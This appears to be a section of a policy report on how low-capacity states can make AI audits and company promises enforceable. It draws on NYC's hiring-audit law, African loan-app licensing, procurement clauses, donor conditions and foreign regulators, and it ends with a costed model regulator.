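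For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers about five months after the law took effect and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, which covers a tool only if the employer relies on that tool alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers judge this for themselves. Two companies can use identical software and only one may need an audit. An outsider who finds no report can't tell whether the employer has no such tool, believes the law does not apply or is ignoring it. Galdon Clavell and Magaard write that fewer than 5 per cent of covered employers published an audit, but nobody knows how many of the 391 were covered.

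Employers also have a reason not to publish bad results. A published audit gives claimants evidence, and a discrimination case can cost much more than the $547,500 maximum for a single violation that continues for a year. Nearly all of the reports the students found showed ratios above 0.8. Perhaps most hiring tools are fair by that measure, or perhaps, as with forest certificates, those with the least to fear were the most willing to publish.

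*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the law's rules also don't settle how auditors get access to the tool, what evidence they collect or how they should interpret it. Most employers rent their tools from vendors, so the employer and its auditor may not be able to see the training data. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) raise concerns in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* about the reliability of the data and the groups the tests cover. Their company, Eticas, built software that helps employers comply with the law.

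Enforcement was also weak. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints from people who often could not know that a tool had rejected them. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a review in which the New York State Comptroller called the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 ineffective. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, 75 per cent never reached the department. The department had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the department's documentation was incomplete.

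The department had not used its own enforcement workbook for these checks or consulted the city's technology office, so skills available in the city government went unused. The department has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including asking employers to demonstrate their tools where appropriate. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reported in November that the department had a new commissioner and more money and staff, and advised companies to list their automated hiring tools. It is too early to tell whether more employers will publish audits.

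New York's experience is a warning to poorer governments that hope to save on inspectors by making companies hire auditors. Someone still has to read the reports, test some of the results and know which companies the law covers. Gujarat's pollution board at least knew which plants needed an audit.

### AI audits and the six conditions

The six conditions that seemed to separate effective private schemes from cosmetic ones apply differently to each product.

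| Condition | Management certificate | Audit of a deployed system | Frontier assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A breach costs the company something | It may lose the certificate | Only if a funder, buyer or regulator acts on the report | Mostly bad publicity |
| The auditor does not depend on the company | Weak, since the organisation hires its certifier | Better when a funder hires the auditor | Weak, since the developer controls access and may pay |
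| Outsiders can measure the outcome | No, the certifier need not test any system | Yes, if they can get the records or test the system themselves | Partly, through the public version of the model |
| People affected can complain | Only if the organisation has its own procedure | Not normally through the audit | Not normally through the assessment |
| The results are public | The certificate may be, without the findings behind it | Whoever commissioned the audit usually decides | As far as the contract allows |
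| Some state stands behind the rule | Seldom in host states | Seldom in host states | Partly, in the EU |

Audits of deployed systems come closest to inspection, because they can measure what a system does to people. Auditors can sometimes work without the operator's permission. Three academic studies in India tested commercial face and speech recognition services and found that they worked much worse on Indian faces and voices than on Western benchmarks. Researchers at the University of Buenos Aires used the published method to reconstruct a model that predicted teenage pregnancy in the Argentine province of Salta, and found contaminated training data. Outside testing is harder when a welfare office keeps both the model and the results to itself.

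Galdon Clavell and Magaard want auditors to gather evidence from the communities a system affects, partly because official records leave out people such as migrant children, about whom the child-welfare model had little data. This would improve the audit, but a family that a caseworker wrongly investigated would still need somewhere to appeal.

Frontier assessments have some legal support in Europe. Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI promise to undergo independent evaluation if they can find qualified evaluators, and in return regulators presume they comply with the AI Act. Other countries may benefit when the developer sells the same model there, but their officials have no right to see the full report or choose what the evaluators test.

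A court in Buenos Aires used a power that voluntary auditors lack when it ordered technical examinations of the city's facial recognition system. The city was using the system to find fugitives, and two civil society organisations, ODIA and CELS, had challenged it as unconstitutional. The examinations found that the city had used it to search for more than 15,000 people who were not on the list of fugitives. In 2022 a judge declared the system unconstitutional.

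## How can a state with few staff make company promises binding?

The judge who stopped Buenos Aires' facial recognition system applied the constitution, not an AI law. A state with few officials also has consumer and data protection law, a purchasing budget, and some influence over what donors fund and which apps a store carries. It can use each of these to penalize a company for breaking a voluntary promise.

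### Laws already in force

A consumer authority can treat a broken public promise as a misleading statement. If a lender advertises that a person reviews every application and nobody does, the authority has to prove only that the claim was false, which does not require understanding the lender's model.

Kenya's competition authority uses its general powers against digital lenders. It investigated 915 consumer complaints in the year to June 2025 and closed 57 per cent of them, according to Mwanaspoti's *Complaints about digital lenders jump five times* (2026). Consumers saved 21.4 million shillings, or about 41,000 shillings ($315) per closed case. In one of these cases, a licensed lender had added charges that raised a loan of 177,720 shillings to 500,000, and the authority got the added amount waived.

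The method depends on complaints, and the authority closed some cases because the borrower had no evidence. Someone refused a loan by a model has even less evidence. Data protection law may let her ask what data the lender held on her, but Global Voices' *Kenyan money lending apps invade borrowers’ privacy to recover debts* (2024) reports that a lack of resources and legal loopholes slowed Kenya's data commissioner.

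Cases against large foreign companies take much longer. Nigeria's Federal Competition and Consumer Protection Commission and the country's data protection agency investigated Meta's handling of WhatsApp users' data for 38 months before the commission fined the company $220 million in July 2024. The fine did not require an AI law, and a tribunal upheld it in April 2025.

### Clauses in a purchase contract

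When the government is the customer, it can write a developer's promises into the contract. An audit clause lets an independent examiner test the system on the buyer's own records, and a publication clause requires the report to be made public. An exit clause lets the buyer leave without penalty and take its data. The audit and publication clauses are weak without an exit clause, because a ministry that cannot change supplier has little leverage.

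Amsterdam wrote standard clauses of this kind for buying algorithms, and the EU later drew on them for its model contract for public buyers of AI. A poorer government can adapt the text without paying for it. One lawyer might need a few weeks to adapt it and a few days for each later contract, although somebody must still read the audits.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard point out that when the documentation, the training process and the people affected are in three jurisdictions, each company in the supply chain can truthfully say that the duty belongs to another. The main supplier should therefore have to pass the clauses on to its subcontractors.

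Contracts cover only what the state buys, so they do not bind a private lender. The agency buying a system may also prefer not to know how often it is wrong. At Tema, importers could learn from a publication clause how often the customs software's valuations proved right, but the revenue authority gains from high valuations. A central purchasing office or the national auditor would be better placed to enforce that clause.

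### Conditions on loans and grants

Many public AI projects in poor countries run on foreign money. Galdon Clavell and Magaard estimate dedicated funding for AI in development at $350 million to $600 million a year, most of it from about a dozen institutions. They know of none that makes independent evaluation a binding condition. The World Bank's Environmental and Social Framework, which sets out what borrowers must do to protect people and nature, does not mention AI.

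They want funders to write five conditions into their agreements:

1. Independent evaluation runs from design through deployment, in proportion to the system's power over people, and the deployment budget pays for it.
2. Evaluators measure what happens to people, with help from local experts and the communities affected.
3. The funder adds AI risk to the checks it already makes on applicants and projects.
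4. The contract guarantees publication before there are any findings to suppress.
5. Money for testing goes to open tools that work with any model, not to one vendor's.

Medical journals set a precedent in 2005, when their editors refused to publish trials that researchers had not registered beforehand. Registrations tripled within two years without a new law. Among large publicly funded heart trials, the share reporting a benefit fell from 57 per cent before registration became compulsory to 8 per cent afterwards, though other changes in those trials may have contributed.

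The host state needs almost no staff for this because the funder checks compliance. If 3 per cent of the funding went to evaluation (a hypothetical share), that would provide $10.5 million to $18 million a year, enough to pay for several hundred audits at $25,000 each.

The child-welfare audit gives reason for doubt, because the system's funder prompted it and the report was still never published. A host government should therefore itself insist on the publication condition when it signs the loan. Funders also have favoured suppliers. In May 2026 Anthropic and the Gates Foundation announced a $200 million partnership covering health, education and economic mobility, and Galdon Clavell and Magaard warn that many services will then depend on one commercial model, tested against its own vendor's benchmarks. A lender that needs no grant is not bound by the conditions at all.

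### Licence checks by app stores

Loan apps in Africa and Asia became notorious for copying borrowers' contact lists and messaging their friends and employers when a payment was late. In January 2023 Google began to require lenders in Kenya and Nigeria to show a local regulator's approval before it would carry their apps in its Play Store. At least 83 per cent of smartphones in Africa used Google's Android system, according to Semafor's *Google is Africa's fintech loan regulator*, so a lender outside the store lost most of its market.

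Under its *Financial Services* policy, Google now asks loan apps for proof of a licence or approval in seven countries. It also bans loan apps everywhere from reading contacts and photos, and rejects apps offering personal loans that fall due in full within 60 days. For Kenya, Google accepts only companies listed in the Central Bank of Kenya's *Directory of Digital Credit Providers* (2026). In India, it gave loan apps until 28 January 2026 to get onto the Reserve Bank's public list. The state decides who is fit to lend, and Google, which has far more reach, keeps other lenders out of its app store.

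Kenya's data commissioner reported a 75% decline in cases of digital lenders harassing borrowers about two years after licensing began (Business Quest, *Harrassment Cases of Borrowers by Digital Lenders Decline by 75%*). Nigeria's regulator reported an 80% drop in loan app harassment, but its chief executive warned that registered companies might still break the law (Dan-Awoh, 2023, *FCCPC reports 80% drop in loan app harassment*).

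Later evidence is worse. Complaints to Kenya's competition authority about digital lenders rose from 67 to 355 in the year to June 2025. These were mainly about misleading claims and unfair conduct, so harassment could still have fallen. More lending also produces more complaints. But several of the lenders complained about were licensed. Mwanaspoti's *Cash-thirsty Kenyans tap 5.5m loans from digital lenders* describes a licensed company still urging people to press their contacts for repayment. Borrowers whom Kim and Duvendack (2025) interviewed in Kenya also described aggressive collection and exorbitant interest.

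Loan-app harassment was still rampant in Nigeria in October 2025, according to Nairametrics' *FCCPC registered loan apps surge to 492 amid N100 million penalty rule* (2025). By January 2026, the data protection agency was investigating more than 400 privacy cases involving loan apps, Ozibo (2026) reports in *FCCPC begins enforcement on unregistered loan apps, revokes conditional approvals*.

The figures for India count apps rather than borrowers. The Indian Ministry of Finance's *Illegal Loan Apps* (2024) reports that Google removed more than 2,500 loan apps between April 2021 and July 2022, and more than 2,200 between September 2022 and August 2023. The second number is nearly as large as the first, which suggests that new apps kept replacing the old ones.

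The best test of the system is *The Cost of Convenience* (Akanji, Egele and Stringhini, 2026), which examined 435 loan apps from Kenya, Nigeria and three Asian countries. Android apps must declare which parts of the phone they want to read, so the researchers compared these declarations with each country's rules and with Google's. Among the apps that regulators had approved, 141 asked for access that national rules forbid and 147 for access that Google forbids. In Nigeria, 92 of 191 approved apps broke the national rules. Asking for access doesn't prove misuse, but when the researchers ran 148 suspicious apps, 37 began sending out sensitive data before the user had registered.

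Google could therefore learn from a licence that a company existed and had filed its papers, but little about its app. Some apps also exploited the difference between the two sets of rules. Google bans apps from reading the contact list but not the call log, which a lender can use to work out whom the borrower knows.

After Akanji and colleagues reported the apps, Google removed 93 of them. A small regulator could copy their check because it takes little staff time. Experts needed several hours to turn one country's rules into a list of forbidden permissions, but language models produced a usable list in under two minutes for an expert to confirm. The regulator could run the check before granting a licence and again at renewal.

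Licensing takes more staff. Kenya's central bank had received more than 800 applications since 2022 and approved 252 by mid-2026. At that pace, the rest would take about nine years. Honest lenders lose business while they wait, and borrowers lose as well. In TechCabal's *Nigeria’s loan apps are pulling back from the small loans*, a borrower said the apps had been a source of quick cash until many lenders cut back under the crackdown.

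Google can also change its policy at any time, and Semafor noted that the company was moving into digital lending itself. Nigeria's 2025 regulations reduce that risk by putting duties on the platforms that host apps, according to Templars, a Nigerian law firm. An AI regulator could use the same method by publishing a list of audited credit or medical systems and requiring app stores, payment companies and resellers to refuse any that are not on it.

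### A contract with the people affected

In Lesotho, contracts did a labour inspectorate's job. In 2019, after investigators reported that supervisors in a Taiwanese company's jeans factories were coercing women into sex, Levi Strauss and two other buyers signed agreements with local unions and women's groups. The buyers committed to cutting their orders if the factory owner did not cooperate, and an independent office received and investigated workers' complaints.

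An AI developer or a lender could sign a similar contract with a consumer association. The company might promise to answer complaints within 14 days, open its records to an independent reviewer and pay compensation from a fund. The state would need only a court willing to enforce the contract. In 2023, American screenwriters won enforceable limits on studios' use of AI, so AI is not too technical for such a contract.

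Companies rarely sign without pressure, though, and they signed the Bangladesh Accord only after more than a thousand people had died. The affected people also have to be organised. The freight forwarders who went on strike at Tema are organised, so they could bargain with the customs authority and its vendor. People refused credit by a model don't know one another, which makes it harder for them to organise.

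### A shared regional office

Five small Caribbean states have shared a telecommunications authority, ECTEL, since 2000. It employs the specialists and advises all five governments, and each state's national commission issues the licences. If five countries each needed six AI officials, they would need 30 in total. With a shared office of 12 plus one official in each capital, they would need 17. A company would also lose more by leaving five markets than by leaving one.

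A regional office could accredit auditors too, which Galdon Clavell and Magaard recommend so that the region does not simply import certifiers from richer countries. The main drawback is the time it would take to set up. The African Union adopted its convention on cybersecurity and personal data in 2014, but it took effect only in 2023. National officials must also act on the office's findings, and a government that wants a data centre may choose not to. Regulators could start sooner by accepting one another's audits, which requires no treaty.

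### Enforcement from abroad

Most states that host no leading AI developer have few laws aimed at such companies. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, found that only 22 per cent of the relevant provisions were binding. Of the 20 jurisdictions, which exclude the United States and China, only the EU legally required model developers to evaluate their models. A person in Accra or Nairobi may therefore depend on officials in Brussels, Sacramento or Washington.

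| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Possible gain for users abroad | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025; the Commission can fine them since August 2026 | Safer models, if the developer sells the same one everywhere | AI that companies neither sell in the EU nor use to produce results there |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it | Harm short of a catastrophe |
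| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025; due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Published safety plans, and reports of serious incidents to the state within 72 hours | Harm short of a catastrophe |
| US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) inquiry | Under way; the FTC demanded documents and testimony in October 2026 | Action against false safety claims | Honest errors, and claims nobody made |

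Schwab and colleagues describe a dispute over whether EU rules protect people elsewhere. One view is that a developer can prepare thorough documents for European customers and give others less, at little cost, because it has already built the expensive part. The other is that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and a separate version for each market would cost more than one safe version. Each view can be right about different safeguards. A model trained to refuse help with a weapon will probably refuse in every country, but a risk assessment for a bank in Lyon doesn't protect a borrower in Lagos. The EU has also moved to postpone the duties most relevant to that borrower, which cover high-risk uses such as credit scoring, from August 2026 to December 2027.

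SB 53 comes closest to making a company's promise binding. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation if a large developer does not follow its published framework. But the developer still writes the framework and can revise it. The law focuses on catastrophes, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, so a thousand wrongly refused loans would not count. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison that also found no mechanism for adding up small related incidents and no duty to report near misses. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, so neither state's law is secure.

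The FTC uses its much older power over unfair or deceptive practices. In October it subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Each 50-page demand covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. Anthropic warned that the inquiry could force it to change the design of its models. Such changes might reach users everywhere.

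American law explicitly lets the FTC act on deception in foreign commerce, and seek restitution for foreign victims, if important conduct took place in the United States. Congress has renewed this power until September 2027. The FTC does not have to use it for Kenyans or Ghanaians, and a foreign regulator can send evidence but cannot make the FTC open a case. If a developer claims that its safeguards work in Swahili, a small team could test the claim in a few days and send the results to the FTC and the European Commission.

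It is harder for a host state to get evidence from a developer. Dias explains that an American privacy law stops companies from giving foreign authorities the content of users' communications, even anonymized, unless the two governments have a suitable agreement. A host state that wants a developer's records should get them from the local lender or hospital, or start negotiating such an agreement.

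### Six officials and 20 systems

Chowdhury and Das advise poor countries to fund one regulator with real authority and to begin with two or three sectors. Suppose a country does this for lending, health and welfare, with a regulator of six officials. The regulator registers the 20 AI systems that could do people the most harm and has each one audited once a year. It assigns auditors by lot, pays them from a levy on the organisations that use the systems, has independent engineers repeat four of the audits, and publishes all results.

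All figures below are invented. An office of six officials, who each work 220 days a year and cost $20,000, has 1,320 working days and a wage bill of $120,000 a year.

| Task | Staff days | Outside costs |
|---|---|---|
| Register the systems and set limits on errors (5 days each) | 100 | |
| Draw lots, hire auditors and secure access (6 days each) | 120 | |
| 20 audits at $25,000 | | $500,000 |
| Read the reports and follow them up (10 days each) | 200 | |
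| Four back-checks at $15,000 (20 days each) | 80 | $60,000 |
| 600 complaints (half a day each) | 300 | |
| Five enforcement cases (40 days each) | 200 | |
| Publish the results (2 days each) | 40 | |
| Collect the levy, report to parliament, run the website and complaints line | 80 | $40,000 |
| Total | 1,120 | $600,000 |

Including wages, the scheme costs $720,000 a year, or $36,000 per system. A lender that decides 120,000 applications a year would pay a levy of 30 cents for each. If auditors are scarce and charge $50,000, the levy rises to $61,000 per system, or 51 cents per application. A flat levy would be hard on a small clinic, so it should grow with the number of people affected.

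The officials have 200 days left for training, illness and court appeals. Handling 1,000 complaints instead of 600 would use up all of those days. The lender or clinic should therefore have to answer each complaint first, and the office should take only those the lender or clinic handles badly. If the officials did the audits themselves, at 50 days each, they would need another 1,000 days a year, or between four and five more people with skills that ministries struggle to find.

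If four of 20 audited systems are chosen at random for a back-check, each audit has a 20 per cent chance of being checked again. Suppose five audit firms do four audits each, and a firm can save $10,000 by skipping the measurements on one of them. If a firm caught doing this is banned for a year and loses $100,000 in fees, its expected loss from cheating is $20,000, twice what it saves. If back-checks detect only half of such cheating, the expected loss falls to $10,000, which only equals the saving, so the ban should last at least two years.

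The office needs legal power to demand access, collect the levy and suspend a system. Registration should lapse automatically when no audit arrives, as often happened in Gujarat. The office should collect the levy in advance so that it doesn't lose income by suspending a payer. Since so few people have audited deployed AI in these regions, the office might begin with five systems and pair foreign auditors with local universities.

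Annual audits will miss a fault that appears between them unless somebody complains. The scheme also does not cover systems beyond the first twenty, or the underlying model, which a foreign developer can change at any time.

### Retaliation, exit, capture and abuse

Dias fears that governments which copy the EU's demands on foreign companies will face the same tariff threats as the EU, with less economic power to withstand them and often while depending on foreign aid. A state can lower this risk by regulating the user of the system instead of its maker. The scheme's levy and audits apply to lenders and clinics in the country, whichever company's model they use, so a trading partner would find it harder to call them discriminatory. Acting with neighbouring states also helps. A powerful government could still retaliate, and a country that sells most of its exports to one buyer may decide that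 even a fair rule is too risky.

Companies may also threaten to leave. After the Nigerian fine, Meta said in court papers that it might have to shut Facebook and Instagram in the country, but it kept both running. Nigeria is a very large market, so a small country could not count on the same result. But a local bank or hospital cannot move abroad, and it can often switch to an open-weight model if a developer withdraws. Small lenders might stop making small loans, as some Nigerian ones did. A cheaper audit for low-risk lenders would limit that loss, but some people would probably still lose access to credit.

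Google helped pay for Nigeria's AI strategy, and a company with that much influence could also shape the rules that an AI regulator applies. Local firms can do the same. *Digital credit providers, regulatory frameworks and structural power* argues that the market power of banks and of Safaricom, Kenya's dominant mobile money company, kept the country's 2021 lending law focused almost entirely on previously unregulated lenders. A levy set by law is safer than a donation, because the company cannot withdraw it when it dislikes a decision. Choosing auditors by lot stops a company from picking its own, and publication lets outsiders see whose systems the office leaves alone. None of this prevents capture earlier, when lawmakers decide which systems the law covers. Parliament should at least require every company that pays for a strategy or a draft law to disclose the sum.

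A government could also use the powers to demand records and switch off systems to watch its critics or silence a news site. The law can limit the office to named uses such as credit, health and welfare, and give it no power over what people publish. Auditors can work on records without names, and a judge can review any suspension within days. The list of 20 should include government systems, since the worst cases may be among them. Where the courts do not constrain the government, such an office could do more harm than good. People there are better served by donors' conditions, enforceable contracts with local groups, and evidence sent to regulators abroad.
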